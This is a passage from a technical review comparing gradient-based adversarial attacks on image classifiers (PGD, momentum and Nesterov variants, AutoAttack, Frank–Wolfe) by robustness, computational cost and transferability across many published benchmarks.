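Doldo and colleagues ran PGD with and without cycle detection on all 12 models. Both versions stopped at the first success, so the savings below come from cycle detection alone. The two versions gave the same robust accuracy to two decimal places on every model.

| Model and dataset | Robust accuracy | Iterations without detection (millions) | Iterations with detection (millions) | Saving | Mean iterations per surviving image |
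|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.15% | 29.11 | 2.68 | 90.8% | 91 |
| ViT-B-ConvStem, ImageNet | 55.03% | 27.56 | 16.07 | 41.7% | 583 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 4.83 | 0.18 | 96.2% | 37 |
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 4.53 | 4.45 | 1.7% | 983 |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 6.21 | 3.37 | 45.7% | 542 |
| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 5.97 | 0.22 | 96.4% | 35 |

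The method cut iterations by about 90% or more on eight models, by 41% to 46% on two, and by under 2% on the other two. The last two came from the same earlier work on combining accuracy with robustness, but Doldo and colleagues do not explain why PGD so rarely cycles on them. An evaluator therefore can't predict the saving on a new model, but trying the method adds little running time. On most models, running time fell by nearly the same percentage as iterations, and in the worst case it rose by 2%.

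The saving from cycle detection also depends on the iteration limit. On ConvNeXt-L, half of the surviving images ran for at least 82 iterations before a cycle ended the attack, so cycle detection would save little in a 20-step test. With a limit of 100, it saved between 20% and 60% of iterations in several cases.

### Longer runs, restarts and better starts

Once a run has cycled, more iterations are useless unless the attack restarts from a new point. Doldo and colleagues compared stopping at a cycle with restarting from a random point on the seven CIFAR models, allowing a total of 500 iterations per image.

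On five models, the jumps lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.34 percentage points. Each additional broken image took roughly 65,000 to 100,000 iterations, nearly all of them run on images that the attack still failed to break. On the two models where PGD rarely cycles, robust accuracy was 0.01 and 0.03 points higher with jumps. On those same two models, raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 iterations broke nine and eight more images, at about 240,000 iterations per additional image.

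The small increases are odd. The two versions should behave identically until the first cycle, so the jumping version should break every image the other breaks. The runs may have started from different points, or the gradient calculations may not have been perfectly repeatable.

Restarting an attack when it begins to cycle also makes better use of a limited number of iterations than restarting on a fixed schedule. If an evaluator allows 100 iterations from each of five points and a run starts cycling after 40, the other 60 are wasted. Croce and Hein used this schedule for fixed-step PGD in their wider comparison with Auto-PGD, so Doldo and colleagues consider that comparison not completely fair.

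The quality of the starting points can matter more than their number. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* tested several attacks on four defended CIFAR-10 models, running each attack five times for 100 iterations. The five runs of I-FGSM should be identical. Using PGD instead lowered robust accuracy by only 0.09 to 0.24 points on three models, and by 2.02 points on the fourth.

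The paper then used earlier successes to choose the starts. Its first starts spread out the network's outputs, as in *Diversity can be Transferred*. It recorded which output directions led to adversarial examples and favoured similar directions in later starts. Adding this to PGD lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.42 to 1.04 points on the first three models and by 14.90 points on the fourth, and took ten extra steps per run.

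Another way to save computation is to stop attacking images that seem unlikely to yield an adversarial example. Before each restart, the same paper ranks the remaining images by loss and drops the lowest. The share it drops starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The images that remain get more iterations, from 25 in the first run up to 50 in later ones.

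Under the same total budget, this lowered accuracy by another 0.04 to 0.14 points on the first three models and by 1.36 on the fourth. Unlike cycle detection, dropping images can miss adversarial examples that the full attack would have found. The result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, because every dropped image counts as correctly classified.

Changing the loss can also strengthen an attack more than adding restarts. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes adversarial training that reuses old adversarial examples, tested six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with two versions of PGD. One ran 40 iterations from each of five starts. The other ran 40 iterations on the CW loss, and the paper doesn't mention restarts for it. Robust accuracy was lower under the CW version on five of the six models, by 1.28 to 3.87 points, and 0.19 points higher on the sixth. If the CW version ran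 only once, it computed a fifth as many gradients.

A simpler attack can still match a more sophisticated one if it is given enough computation. Croce and Hein retested one CIFAR-10 defence whose earlier evaluation had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 gradients per image. That evaluation reported 52.81% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reached 52.84% with far less computation.

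### Passes for one surviving image

The table below lists the number of passes each attack needs for an image that survives. The counts exclude the single forward pass that checks the final image and the occasional extra pass at the start or end of a run.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM, 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| NI-FGSM with five scaled copies, 10 steps | 50 | 50 | 100 |
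| PGD, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| AutoAttack: Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AutoAttack: targeted Auto-PGD | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| AutoAttack: targeted FAB | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 |
| AutoAttack: Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| **AutoAttack, all four parts** | **7,800** | **1,900** | **9,700** |

Lin and colleagues also introduced SI-NI-FGSM, a version of NI-FGSM that divides the pixel values of the look-ahead image by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 at every step and averages the gradients from the five copies. It therefore uses five times as much computation as plain NI-FGSM at the same number of steps. They also report that NI-FGSM needs fewer iterations than MI-FGSM for the same transfer success. Their test covered runs of 4 to 16 iterations, so the saving is at most 12 gradients per image.

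The targeted parts of AutoAttack try to make the model predict each of nine chosen wrong classes, with 100 iterations for each. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It accounts for almost two thirds of AutoAttack's forward passes.

The count for FAB assumes two forward passes per iteration, one for the gradient and one to check the new image. Measurements in the Adaptive Auto Attack paper support this. On Carmon2019, the CIFAR-10 model in the earlier table, AutoAttack used 47.1 million forward and 11.7 million backward passes and left 5,953 images unbroken. At 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes per image, the unbroken images account for 46.4 million of the forward passes and 11.3 million of the backward passes. Most of AutoAttack's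 passes are therefore spent on images that survive, as with PGD.

The same model allows a comparison of the total cost of four evaluations, all with a budget of 8/255:

| Evaluation of Carmon2019 | Forward passes (millions) | Backward passes (millions) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 1,000 steps | 6.21 | 6.21 | 62.01% |
| PGD with cycle detection | 3.37 | 3.37 | 62.01% |
| AutoAttack | 47.10 | 11.70 | 59.53% |
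| Adaptive Auto Attack | 4.10 | 2.01 | 59.42% |

Adaptive Auto Attack combines the guided starts with the rule for dropping images. It used fewer total passes than PGD with cycle detection and left robust accuracy 2.59 points lower. It also used the CW loss and a step size that shrank during each run, so the starts and the dropped images can't explain all of the improvement. Ordinary PGD with that loss and step schedule lowered robust accuracy to 60.64% in four runs of 25 iterations, further than the fixed-step attack did with up to 1,000.

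## Results when the attacker has the model's gradients

Dong and colleagues designed MI-FGSM, and Lin and colleagues designed NI-FGSM, to fool networks other than the surrogate. Either attack might still beat PGD on the network whose gradients it uses, because momentum can carry a search past a poor local maximum. Beating PGD in a white-box test would mean fooling the network on images where PGD fails, or fooling it on the same images with fewer gradient computations.

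### Undefended networks

An ordinarily trained network leaves little room for a difference. Lin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | Success rate | Images that survived |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.1% | 329 |
| PGD | 99.5% | 5 |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 1 |
| NI-FGSM | 100% | 0 |

NI-FGSM broke five more images than PGD. If the two attacks were equally strong, an image that only one of them broke would be equally likely to have been broken by either. The chance that the same attack broke all five is then $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%, so such a gap would not be very surprising.

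I-FGSM, which has neither momentum nor a look-ahead, closes four images of the five-image gap. PGD's random start is therefore a likelier cause of its misses than its lack of those features, if it used the short steps that Lin and colleagues list. Sixteen steps of 1.6 units can move a pixel only 25.6 units, and some pixels would have had to move 32.

The budget of 16/255 is four times the 4/255 common in robustness tests on ImageNet. A smaller budget would have left more images on which one attack succeeded and another failed.

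The same paper reports some larger white-box gaps where the baseline was weaker. DIM is a transfer attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing a gradient, which makes it less precise on the attacked network. It succeeded on 93.6% of images against Inception-ResNet-v2. Adding SI-NI-FGSM raised this to 99.1%, an increase too large to attribute to chance. But SI-NI-FGSM also averages gradients over five scaled copies of the image, which could account for the entire gain.

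Li avoided the ceiling by testing smaller budgets. Li compared PGD with the attack described earlier, which adds Nesterov momentum and cycles of falling step sizes. The comparison used a small MNIST network and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with all 10,000 test images from each dataset.

| Dataset and budget | PGD success rate | Li's attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | 9.03% | 13.85% |
| MNIST, 0.10 | 29.41% | 38.37% |
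| MNIST, 0.20 | 87.89% | 91.93% |
| MNIST, 0.30 | 99.56% | 99.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 89.19% | 94.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.15 | 99.12% | 100% |

(These rates count every misclassified image, including the 1.69% of MNIST images and 6.42% of CIFAR-10 images that the networks got wrong before any attack.)

On MNIST the gap is about nine points at a budget of 0.10 and almost zero at 0.30, so testing only at 0.30 would have missed it. Chance can't explain a nine-point gap across thousands of images.

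The comparison was uneven, though. PGD had only five steps of $\epsilon/5$, too few for some pixels to reach their limits from a random start, while Li's attack begins each cycle with a longer step. Li didn't test a version that changed only the momentum or only the steps, so the results don't show which change helped.

Li also reports that the stronger attack takes no extra time. On CIFAR-10 it ran for 266 to 278 seconds, compared with 266 to 269 for PGD. The MNIST timings are too noisy to be useful, because PGD's running time varied from 77 to 100 seconds even though it did the same number of iterations at every budget.

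### How quickly the attacks succeed

Attacks that all reach success rates near 100% can still differ in how many iterations they need. When Lin and colleagues ran MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM for 4 to 16 iterations, NI-FGSM also had the higher success rate on Inception v3, the network whose gradients it used.

That test did not include PGD, so it compares the look-ahead only with ordinary momentum. Each iteration count is also a separate run with its own step size. Under the $\epsilon/T$ rule, a run of four iterations takes steps of 4/255 and a run of 16 takes steps of 1/255. A better result after four iterations might therefore partly reflect how well each attack works with long steps.

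The ranking of the attacks also varies between networks. NI-FGSM gets close to its maximum within a few iterations on Inception v3 and Inception v4, but on Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101 it trails the other iterative attacks for the first three iterations. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, ten steps of I-FGSM fool the network on more images than ten steps of either momentum attack.

Even a consistent lead over PGD would save little computation. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of three iterations to make an undefended ResNet-50 misclassify an image, so a faster attack could save perhaps one or two gradient computations on a typical image. Speed on easy images is also weak evidence of how well an attack works on hard ones, which determine how low robust accuracy goes.

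Plotting loss and success rate by iteration can help show whether an attack reaches a higher loss or only gets there sooner. Lin and Long (2025), in *Logarithm of loss and attack success rates*, plot both for PGD, Diff-PGD and Diff-AdaNAG on three ResNets and a VGG11 network. The names suggest that the two newer attacks use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and that Diff-AdaNAG adds an adaptive form of Nesterov's method. If so, Diff-AdaNAG is better compared with Diff-PGD than with plain PGD, because a gap with plain PGD could come from the diffusion model. Even Diff-AdaNAG and Diff-PGD would differ in how their steps adapt as well as in the look-ahead. The chart's design is useful, but its caption gives no success rates to report.

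### Frank–Wolfe attacks

Momentum can also be added to an attack that needs no projection. The Frank–Wolfe method finds the allowed change $v^k$ that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it:

$$\delta^{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta^{k} + \gamma_k\,v^{k}, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{2}{k+2}$$

The new change is a weighted average of two allowed changes, so it stays in the allowed region. Under a maximum-norm limit, $v^k$ is $\epsilon$ times the sign of the gradient. The first weight, $\gamma_0$, is 1, so the first step produces the FGSM image.

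*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares this method with PGD on undefended networks, but limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Under that limit, $v^k$ puts the entire allowed change on the one value with the steepest gradient. The results below are for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, with ten iterations and a limit of 64/255. The network's accuracy before the attack was 94.37%.

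| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Pixel values changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.19% | 2,957 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 92.08% | 2.8 |
| Frank–Wolfe with momentum | 92.13% | 2.0 |

PGD had almost no effect because it spread a tiny budget over nearly the whole image. If it used the full 64 units, each changed value moved by about 0.02 on the 0–255 scale. Frank–Wolfe could move two or three values by more than 20 units each. This result is weak evidence about PGD under a maximum-norm limit, where changing one pixel value doesn't reduce the budget for the others.

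Adding momentum to the attack left five more images out of 10,000 correctly classified than the attack without it, so it gave no benefit here. Korotkova and Katrutsa suggest that momentum concentrates the change on too few pixels.

Their other claims for Frank–Wolfe need some caution. They measured one Frank–Wolfe step at 1.27 milliseconds per image and one FGSM step at 154 milliseconds. Each computes a single gradient, so the hundredfold difference must come mostly from the code or from how the images were batched. They also report a large advantage for ten-step Frank–Wolfe on a vision transformer, a different type of network, but the four accuracies and the number of changed values in that row are identical to those for the ResNet-56. This is probably a copying error, since five steps of the same attack lowered the transformer's accuracy only from 97.28% to 97.21%.

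### Momentum on 43 defended networks

Defended models give a better test because they still classify many images correctly under attack. The largest comparison comes from Croce and Hein, who attacked 43 models: 31 for CIFAR-10, two for CIFAR-100, nine for MNIST and one for ImageNet. They ran Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three fixed step sizes. Every attack ran for 100 iterations from each of five starting points. The results here are for the cross-entropy loss, and all but the ImageNet figures cover 10,000 test images.

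The momentum was the light form used in Auto-PGD. The comparison does not test the accumulated gradient of MI-FGSM, and it includes no look-ahead.

The table gives robust accuracy for four of the models and the average for all 43. Croce and Hein state two of the averages, and the rest are calculated from their results for individual models.

| Model | PGD, $\epsilon/4$ | Momentum, $\epsilon/4$ | PGD, $2\epsilon$ | Momentum, $2\epsilon$ | Auto-PGD |
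|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 44.81% | 46.46% | 44.99% | 44.56% |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 61.86% | 61.79% | 63.15% | 61.84% | 61.47% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.88% | 90.29% | 91.97% | 91.03% | 89.40% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 66.79% | 66.50% | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% |
| **Average of 43 models** | **55.02%** | **54.84%** | **55.12%** | **54.70%** | **54.00%** |

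With steps of $\epsilon/4$, momentum lowered robust accuracy on 30 models, raised it on seven and made no difference on six. A split that uneven is probably not due to chance, but the effect is very small. The median reduction was 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000.

The average reduction, 0.18 points, is larger because accuracy fell much more on a few models than on the rest. The nine MNIST models account for about 60% of the total reduction. Momentum lowered their robust accuracy by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.09 for the other 34 models. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the search may have to cross more dips in the loss, but Croce and Hein did not test this.

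For AutoAttack, Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD from a single starting point, which left the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues with 44.75% robust accuracy. Five starting points left it with 44.56%. The four extra starts lowered robust accuracy by 0.19 points, about ten times as much as momentum did on the same model with steps of $\epsilon/4$, but they took four times as many gradients as the first run, whereas momentum requires no extra gradients.

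Momentum mattered more when the step was too long. With steps of $2\epsilon$, the median reduction was 0.75 points, and momentum helped on 33 models. With steps of $\epsilon/10$, the average reduction was about 0.08 points, and momentum made the attack weaker on about a third of the models. Much of the benefit of this form of momentum therefore seems to come from making up for a badly chosen step size.

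The exceptions were nine models on which momentum, with steps of $2\epsilon$, weakened the attack by an average of 2.8 points. On the feature scattering defence, it raised robust accuracy from 57.31% to 61.15%. These are the same nine models on which plain PGD with steps of $2\epsilon$ was the strongest of the six versions. Large, almost random jumps seem to work best on models that mask their gradients, so smoothing the jumps with momentum would weaken the attack.

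Momentum with steps of $\epsilon/4$ was most often the strongest of the six versions, but momentum with steps of $2\epsilon$ gave a lower average robust accuracy, 54.70%. The difference was 0.14 points and came from a few unusual models. On one of them, the longer step cut robust accuracy from 13.33% to 5.57%.

On average, Auto-PGD did better than any of the six fixed versions. Croce and Hein report that it outperformed the best of them on 32 of the 43 models, although two of those are exact ties. On six of the other 11, plain PGD with steps of $2\epsilon$ was stronger by 2.2 to 6.8 points, and on the last five the differences were below 0.1.

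Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.84 points more than momentum at $\epsilon/4$ did, with a median difference of 0.25 points. Going by the medians, its changing step size and its return to the best point together lower robust accuracy about eight times as much as adding momentum to PGD with a reasonable fixed step. The average again overstates the typical advantage, because seven of the nine unusual models account for three quarters of it.

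### Nesterov momentum on defended networks

Li's second experiment tested the attacks on 13 defended CIFAR-10 models, using the first 1,000 test images and a budget of 8/255. Li allowed each attack an average of fewer than 100 gradients per image. The average success rate was 36.4% for I-FGSM, 42.4% for PGD and 46.3% for Li's attack, which was the strongest on every model.

Every attack in the paper used the gradients of the model it targeted. The experiment shows that one attack worked well on many models when given access to each. It did not test transfer, although the abstract describes the result as evidence of better transferability.

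The Nesterov-accelerated attack's advantage over PGD ranged from 0.6 to 12.4 percentage points, with a median of 2.4. The smallest advantage, six images, was on a model trained against PGD in the standard way. Three models accounted for about 60% of the total advantage, and Croce and Hein's results suggest that the advantage on two of them may have causes unrelated to Nesterov's method.

Li's attack raised the success rate against the feature scattering defence from 28.1% to 40.4%. Croce and Hein gained 9.5 points on the same defence with plain PGD, just by lengthening the step from $\epsilon/4$ to $2\epsilon$. Li's cycles of long and short steps could have had a similar effect.

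The other model, labelled MMC, went from 42.1% to 54.5%. In Croce and Hein's tests on what appears to be the same defence, neither momentum nor step size changed the results by more than about 0.2 points, but switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss lowered robust accuracy by nearly 12 points. Li doesn't report using different losses for the two attacks, but a 12.4-point increase is hard to attribute to momentum when momentum had almost no effect in Croce and Hein's tests.

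Li's attack may well be a better white-box attack than the PGD it was compared with. But it changes the step sizes, the restarts and the momentum together, and no experiment removes one of them at a time.

None of these comparisons tests NI-FGSM and PGD with equal numbers of gradients on an adversarially trained network. A test that could settle the question would compare three attacks with the same loss, starting points and step sizes: one without momentum, one with momentum, and one with both momentum and the look-ahead. It would have to state how the look-ahead normalises the gradient, because under the published formula NI-FGSM is almost identical to MI-FGSM on a large image. It would also need thousands of images, since an effect as small as the one Croce and Hein measured for momentum would change the result on only a few of them.

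## Results when the attack is transferred to another model

Two attacks can do equally well on the network whose gradients they use but differ widely on another. Lin and colleagues ran PGD and NI-FGSM on Inception v3, and each fooled it on more than 99% of images. When they tested the altered images on Inception v4, a related network, PGD's images fooled it 17.3% of the time and NI-FGSM's 52.6%.

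### Why an attack can fit its surrogate too closely

Lin and colleagues spell out the usual analogy with overfitting, in which the altered pixel values correspond to a network's weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the networks the attacker can't see to the test data. An attack that follows the surrogate's loss too closely may exploit quirks of the surrogate that no other network shares.

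According to Dong and colleagues, momentum's steadier direction may carry an attack past small regions where only the surrogate model makes mistakes. Lin and colleagues expect Nesterov's look-ahead to help the attack escape these regions sooner.

This account is incomplete because momentum and the look-ahead help an attack climb the surrogate's loss, and climbing it more effectively could increase overfitting to the surrogate. The explanation works only if the better maxima of the surrogate's loss also tend to be the ones that other networks share.

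Dong and colleagues offer one experiment as proof of overfitting. They attacked Inception v3 with $T = 1$ to $10$ iterations and tested the images on three other networks. As the number of iterations rose, I-FGSM fooled those networks less often, while MI-FGSM's success rate stayed high. But their algorithm sets the step size to $\epsilon/T$, so the longer I-FGSM runs probably changed the image less, as happened in the similar test by Tao and colleagues, and smaller changes transfer less well.

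MI-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in every case that Dong and colleagues tried, yet it can hardly make larger changes, because FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full $\epsilon$. The size of the change therefore can't be the whole explanation. The direction of MI-FGSM's changes must work better against other networks, though the results don't show why.

### Momentum's first transfer results

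Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. Four networks had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. The other three had ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacked images made on other networks to the training data. Each ordinary network served in turn as the surrogate, giving 24 pairs of a surrogate and an unseen target. The attack budget was 16/255, and I-FGSM and MI-FGSM ran for ten iterations.

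MI-FGSM had the highest success rate in all 24 pairs of surrogate and target models, and in 20 of them it more than doubled I-FGSM's rate. I-FGSM did worse than single-step FGSM in 22 pairs. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target, the success rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM.

The ensemble-trained networks were much harder to fool. On the most resistant one, a version of Inception-ResNet-v2, the same three attacks succeeded on only 4.8%, 4.1% and 7.8% of images. The attack with momentum still had the highest success rate.

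### The comparison in the NI-FGSM paper

Lin and colleagues used the same budget and 1,000 ImageNet images. Their networks were nearly the same, with ResNet-101 in place of ResNet-152. They used Inception v3 as the surrogate for their comparison with PGD. The table's last column is calculated from their results for the six networks whose gradients the attacks never used.

| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-101 | Hardest ensemble-trained network | Average of six unseen networks |
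|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.7% | 24.4% | 4.5% | 16.9% |
| I-FGSM | 20.7% | 15.3% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| PGD | 17.3% | 13.1% | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 52.6% | 41.0% | 6.4% | 29.5% |
| SI-NI-FGSM (five scaled copies) | 76.0% | 67.6% | 17.4% | 49.3% |

NI-FGSM succeeded about three times as often as PGD on average. On the network that was hardest to fool, it succeeded on only 33 more images than PGD (64 against 31). Lin and colleagues say the networks classified almost all the unaltered images correctly, so PGD's 31 successes may include a few images that the network already got wrong.

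The paper prints an average of 20.9% for PGD, but the figures in that row average 22.8%. PGD has the lowest average either way. The printed averages are also misleading because they include the surrogate. I-FGSM's 99.9% success rate on the surrogate raises its average to 23.8%, almost level with FGSM's 24.0%, even though FGSM transferred better to all six other networks.

The paper's settings list a step size of 1.6, but the $\epsilon/T$ rule gives 1. This conflict matters for PGD, which starts from a random point. Even if every step went in the right direction, PGD would change the image by an average of 75% of the budget under the rule and 96% with the listed settings. NI-FGSM could use the whole budget in either case. Some of PGD's deficit may therefore come from smaller changes to the image.

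A bigger fault is that the table has no row for MI-FGSM. NI-FGSM differs from PGD in its starting point, its momentum and its look-ahead, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the look-ahead. Lin and colleagues compare NI-FGSM with MI-FGSM only in a chart covering 4 to 16 iterations, again with Inception v3 as the surrogate. NI-FGSM had the higher success rate on Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 at the same number of iterations. The chart doesn't include the ensemble-trained networks.

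The results from Dong and colleagues are a rough substitute for the missing row. Both papers tested I-FGSM with Inception v3 as the surrogate, and they share five targets. The table shows how many percentage points each momentum attack gained over I-FGSM in its own paper.

| Target | MI-FGSM's gain (Dong and colleagues) | NI-FGSM's gain (Lin and colleagues) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 26.0 | 31.9 | +5.9 |
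| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 28.1 | 32.9 | +4.8 |
| Inception v3, first ensemble-trained version | 7.6 | 9.3 | +1.7 |
| Inception v3, second ensemble-trained version | 8.8 | 7.0 | −1.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 3.7 | 3.5 | −0.2 |

On the two ordinary networks, momentum alone accounts for more than four fifths of NI-FGSM's gain, and the look-ahead adds about five points. The look-ahead makes no consistent difference on the ensemble-trained networks. The two papers chose their images separately and may have used different step sizes, so a difference of a point or two means little.

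### Later tests under common settings

Benchmarks that run every attack with the same code and settings allow a cleaner comparison. The one in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. The unseen targets were of three kinds:

- three convolutional networks, the older design, which applies small filters across the image
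- four vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate
- five defences, including an adversarially trained network and methods that try to clean the image before classifying it.

The averages below are calculated from the benchmark's results for each target. The last two rows show versions of MI-FGSM that alter the image before computing a gradient.

| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences | All 12 targets |
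|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 54.9% | 24.7% | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| MI-FGSM with scaled copies | 62.2% | 38.3% | 36.5% | 43.5% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 64.8% | 40.5% | 38.1% | 45.6% |

Momentum raised the average success rate by 11.5 points, and the look-ahead raised it by another 1.9. Nearly two thirds of the look-ahead's gain came from two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2. The pattern resembles that in the two earlier papers, with a gain of about five points on ordinary convolutional networks and none on defended ones. On the transformers, which neither of those papers tested, the look-ahead added 1.8 points.

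The gap on VGG-16 was 8.6 points, or 86 images. With the L1 normalisation given in the benchmark, the two attacks would be almost identical, so the benchmark's code probably uses a larger look-ahead.

On the adversarially trained network, one of the defences, all four basic attacks had success rates between 39.7% and 40.8%. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, so most of these successes are probably images that the network mislabels even without an attack. Including them in the average makes the attacks look more alike than they are.

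Unlike that benchmark, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) includes results for PGD. It used 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 8/255, and each of ten networks served as the surrogate for attacks on the others. Every attack ran for 100 steps of 1/255, enough to cross a pixel's allowed range six times, so PGD's random start couldn't keep pixels from reaching their limits. PGD and I-FGSM transferred about equally well, with PGD slightly behind in most cases. The random start therefore doesn't seem to help transfer, and PGD's larger deficit in the test by Lin and colleagues may be partly due to short steps.

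Li and colleagues also combined each momentum attack with four random alterations before computing each gradient: adding noise, dropping patches of the perturbation, resizing the image and shifting it. The other networks' average accuracy was then 42.46% under MI-FGSM, 42.45% under NI-FGSM and 42.42% under PI-FGSM, the variant by Wang and colleagues that looks ahead along the latest gradient. The look-ahead's small advantage had disappeared. Perhaps the random alterations already keep the attack from overfitting to the surrogate, but the smaller budget and longer runs could also have contributed.

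Their tests also showed that papers overstate transfer when they feed the altered image straight into the target network, as many do. A classifier in use normally resizes and crops an image before labelling it. With I-FGSM run on ResNet-50, the targets' average accuracy was 86.16% without these steps and 87.79% with them. The 2026 benchmark similarly recommends saving each altered image as an ordinary image file before testing it, because rounding to whole pixel values may undo part of the attack.

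A newer study, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), appears to show that the choice of attack makes no difference to transfer. It tested FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and a variance-tuned MI-FGSM with seven networks and four sets of medical images, running the iterative attacks for ten steps. All six attacks had average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4% on unseen networks.

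These figures are weak evidence about the attacks, because Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet photographs and did not train them further on the medical images. Such networks would misclassify most tissue samples or chest X-rays even without an attack, and the study counts every wrong answer as a success. The study's correlations fit this explanation. The budgets ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, and a sixteenfold increase should make a working attack noticeably stronger, but for the transformers the correlation between success rate and the Euclidean size of the change was only 0.01.

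### Scaled copies and their cost

SI-NI-FGSM gained far more from its scaled copies than NI-FGSM gained from the look-ahead. In the test by Lin and colleagues, the copies added 23.4 points on Inception v4, 11.0 on the hardest ensemble-trained network and 19.8 on average. The copies also required five times as many gradient computations per iteration. Lin and colleagues did not report how NI-FGSM performs with the same number of gradient computations as SI-NI-FGSM.

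More training data usually helps a network generalise, so by analogy, attacking more surrogates should help an attack transfer. Training extra networks takes a lot of computation, so Lin and colleagues use scaled copies of the image and treat the same network as a slightly different surrogate for each copy. This makes sense only if the network still recognises the scaled images. They measured the average loss on four networks, and it hardly changed when they multiplied the pixel values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3. The smallest scale among their five copies is 1/16, or 0.0625, which is below that range.

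In the 2026 benchmark, adding scaled copies to MI-FGSM raised its average success rate on unseen targets by 10.4 points. Random resizing and padding raised it by 12.4 points and needs fewer gradient computations, only one per iteration.

Li and colleagues equalized computation by allowing every method one altered image per iteration. Adding random scaling to their best combination then weakened the attack slightly, raising the targets' average accuracy from 42.42% to 43.12%. Scaling might still help on its own, since the combination already contained four other alterations. But the result suggests that much of the benefit in the original test came from averaging several gradients, which other methods can do too.

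Other attacks that average several gradients also transfer well. EMI-FGSM, which used 11 gradients per iteration in its original form, averaged a 50.9% success rate on the benchmark's 12 unseen targets, compared with 35.0% for NI-FGSM, which uses one. The benchmark's paper recommends that future work report these gradient counts, and notes that several later gradient-based attacks do no better than the variance-tuned MI-FGSM under the same settings.

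### The choice of surrogate

Changing the surrogate can affect the success rate more than adding the look-ahead does. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v4 with MI-FGSM, the success rate was 48.8% with Inception v3 as the surrogate, 48.9% with ResNet-152 and 62.1% with Inception-ResNet-v2. An attacker who doesn't know the target can't tell in advance which surrogate will work best.

Using several surrogates at once makes an attack less dependent on any one of them. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and followed the gradient of the combined loss, which takes one gradient from each network per iteration. With Inception v4 as the unseen target, I-FGSM's success rate rose from 22.8% with its best single surrogate to 61.0% with all three. MI-FGSM reached about 61% with its best single surrogate and 81.2% with all three, so momentum and the extra networks each raised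 the success rate even when the other was already in use.

How well an attack transfers also depends on how the surrogate was trained. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They made adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 brightness levels between a black image and the current one. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means better transfer.

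| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks on both kinds of target, by 35 points on adversarially trained targets and 6 points on ordinary ones. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, PGD attacks likewise transferred much better to an adversarially trained network from an adversarially trained copy than from an ordinarily trained one.

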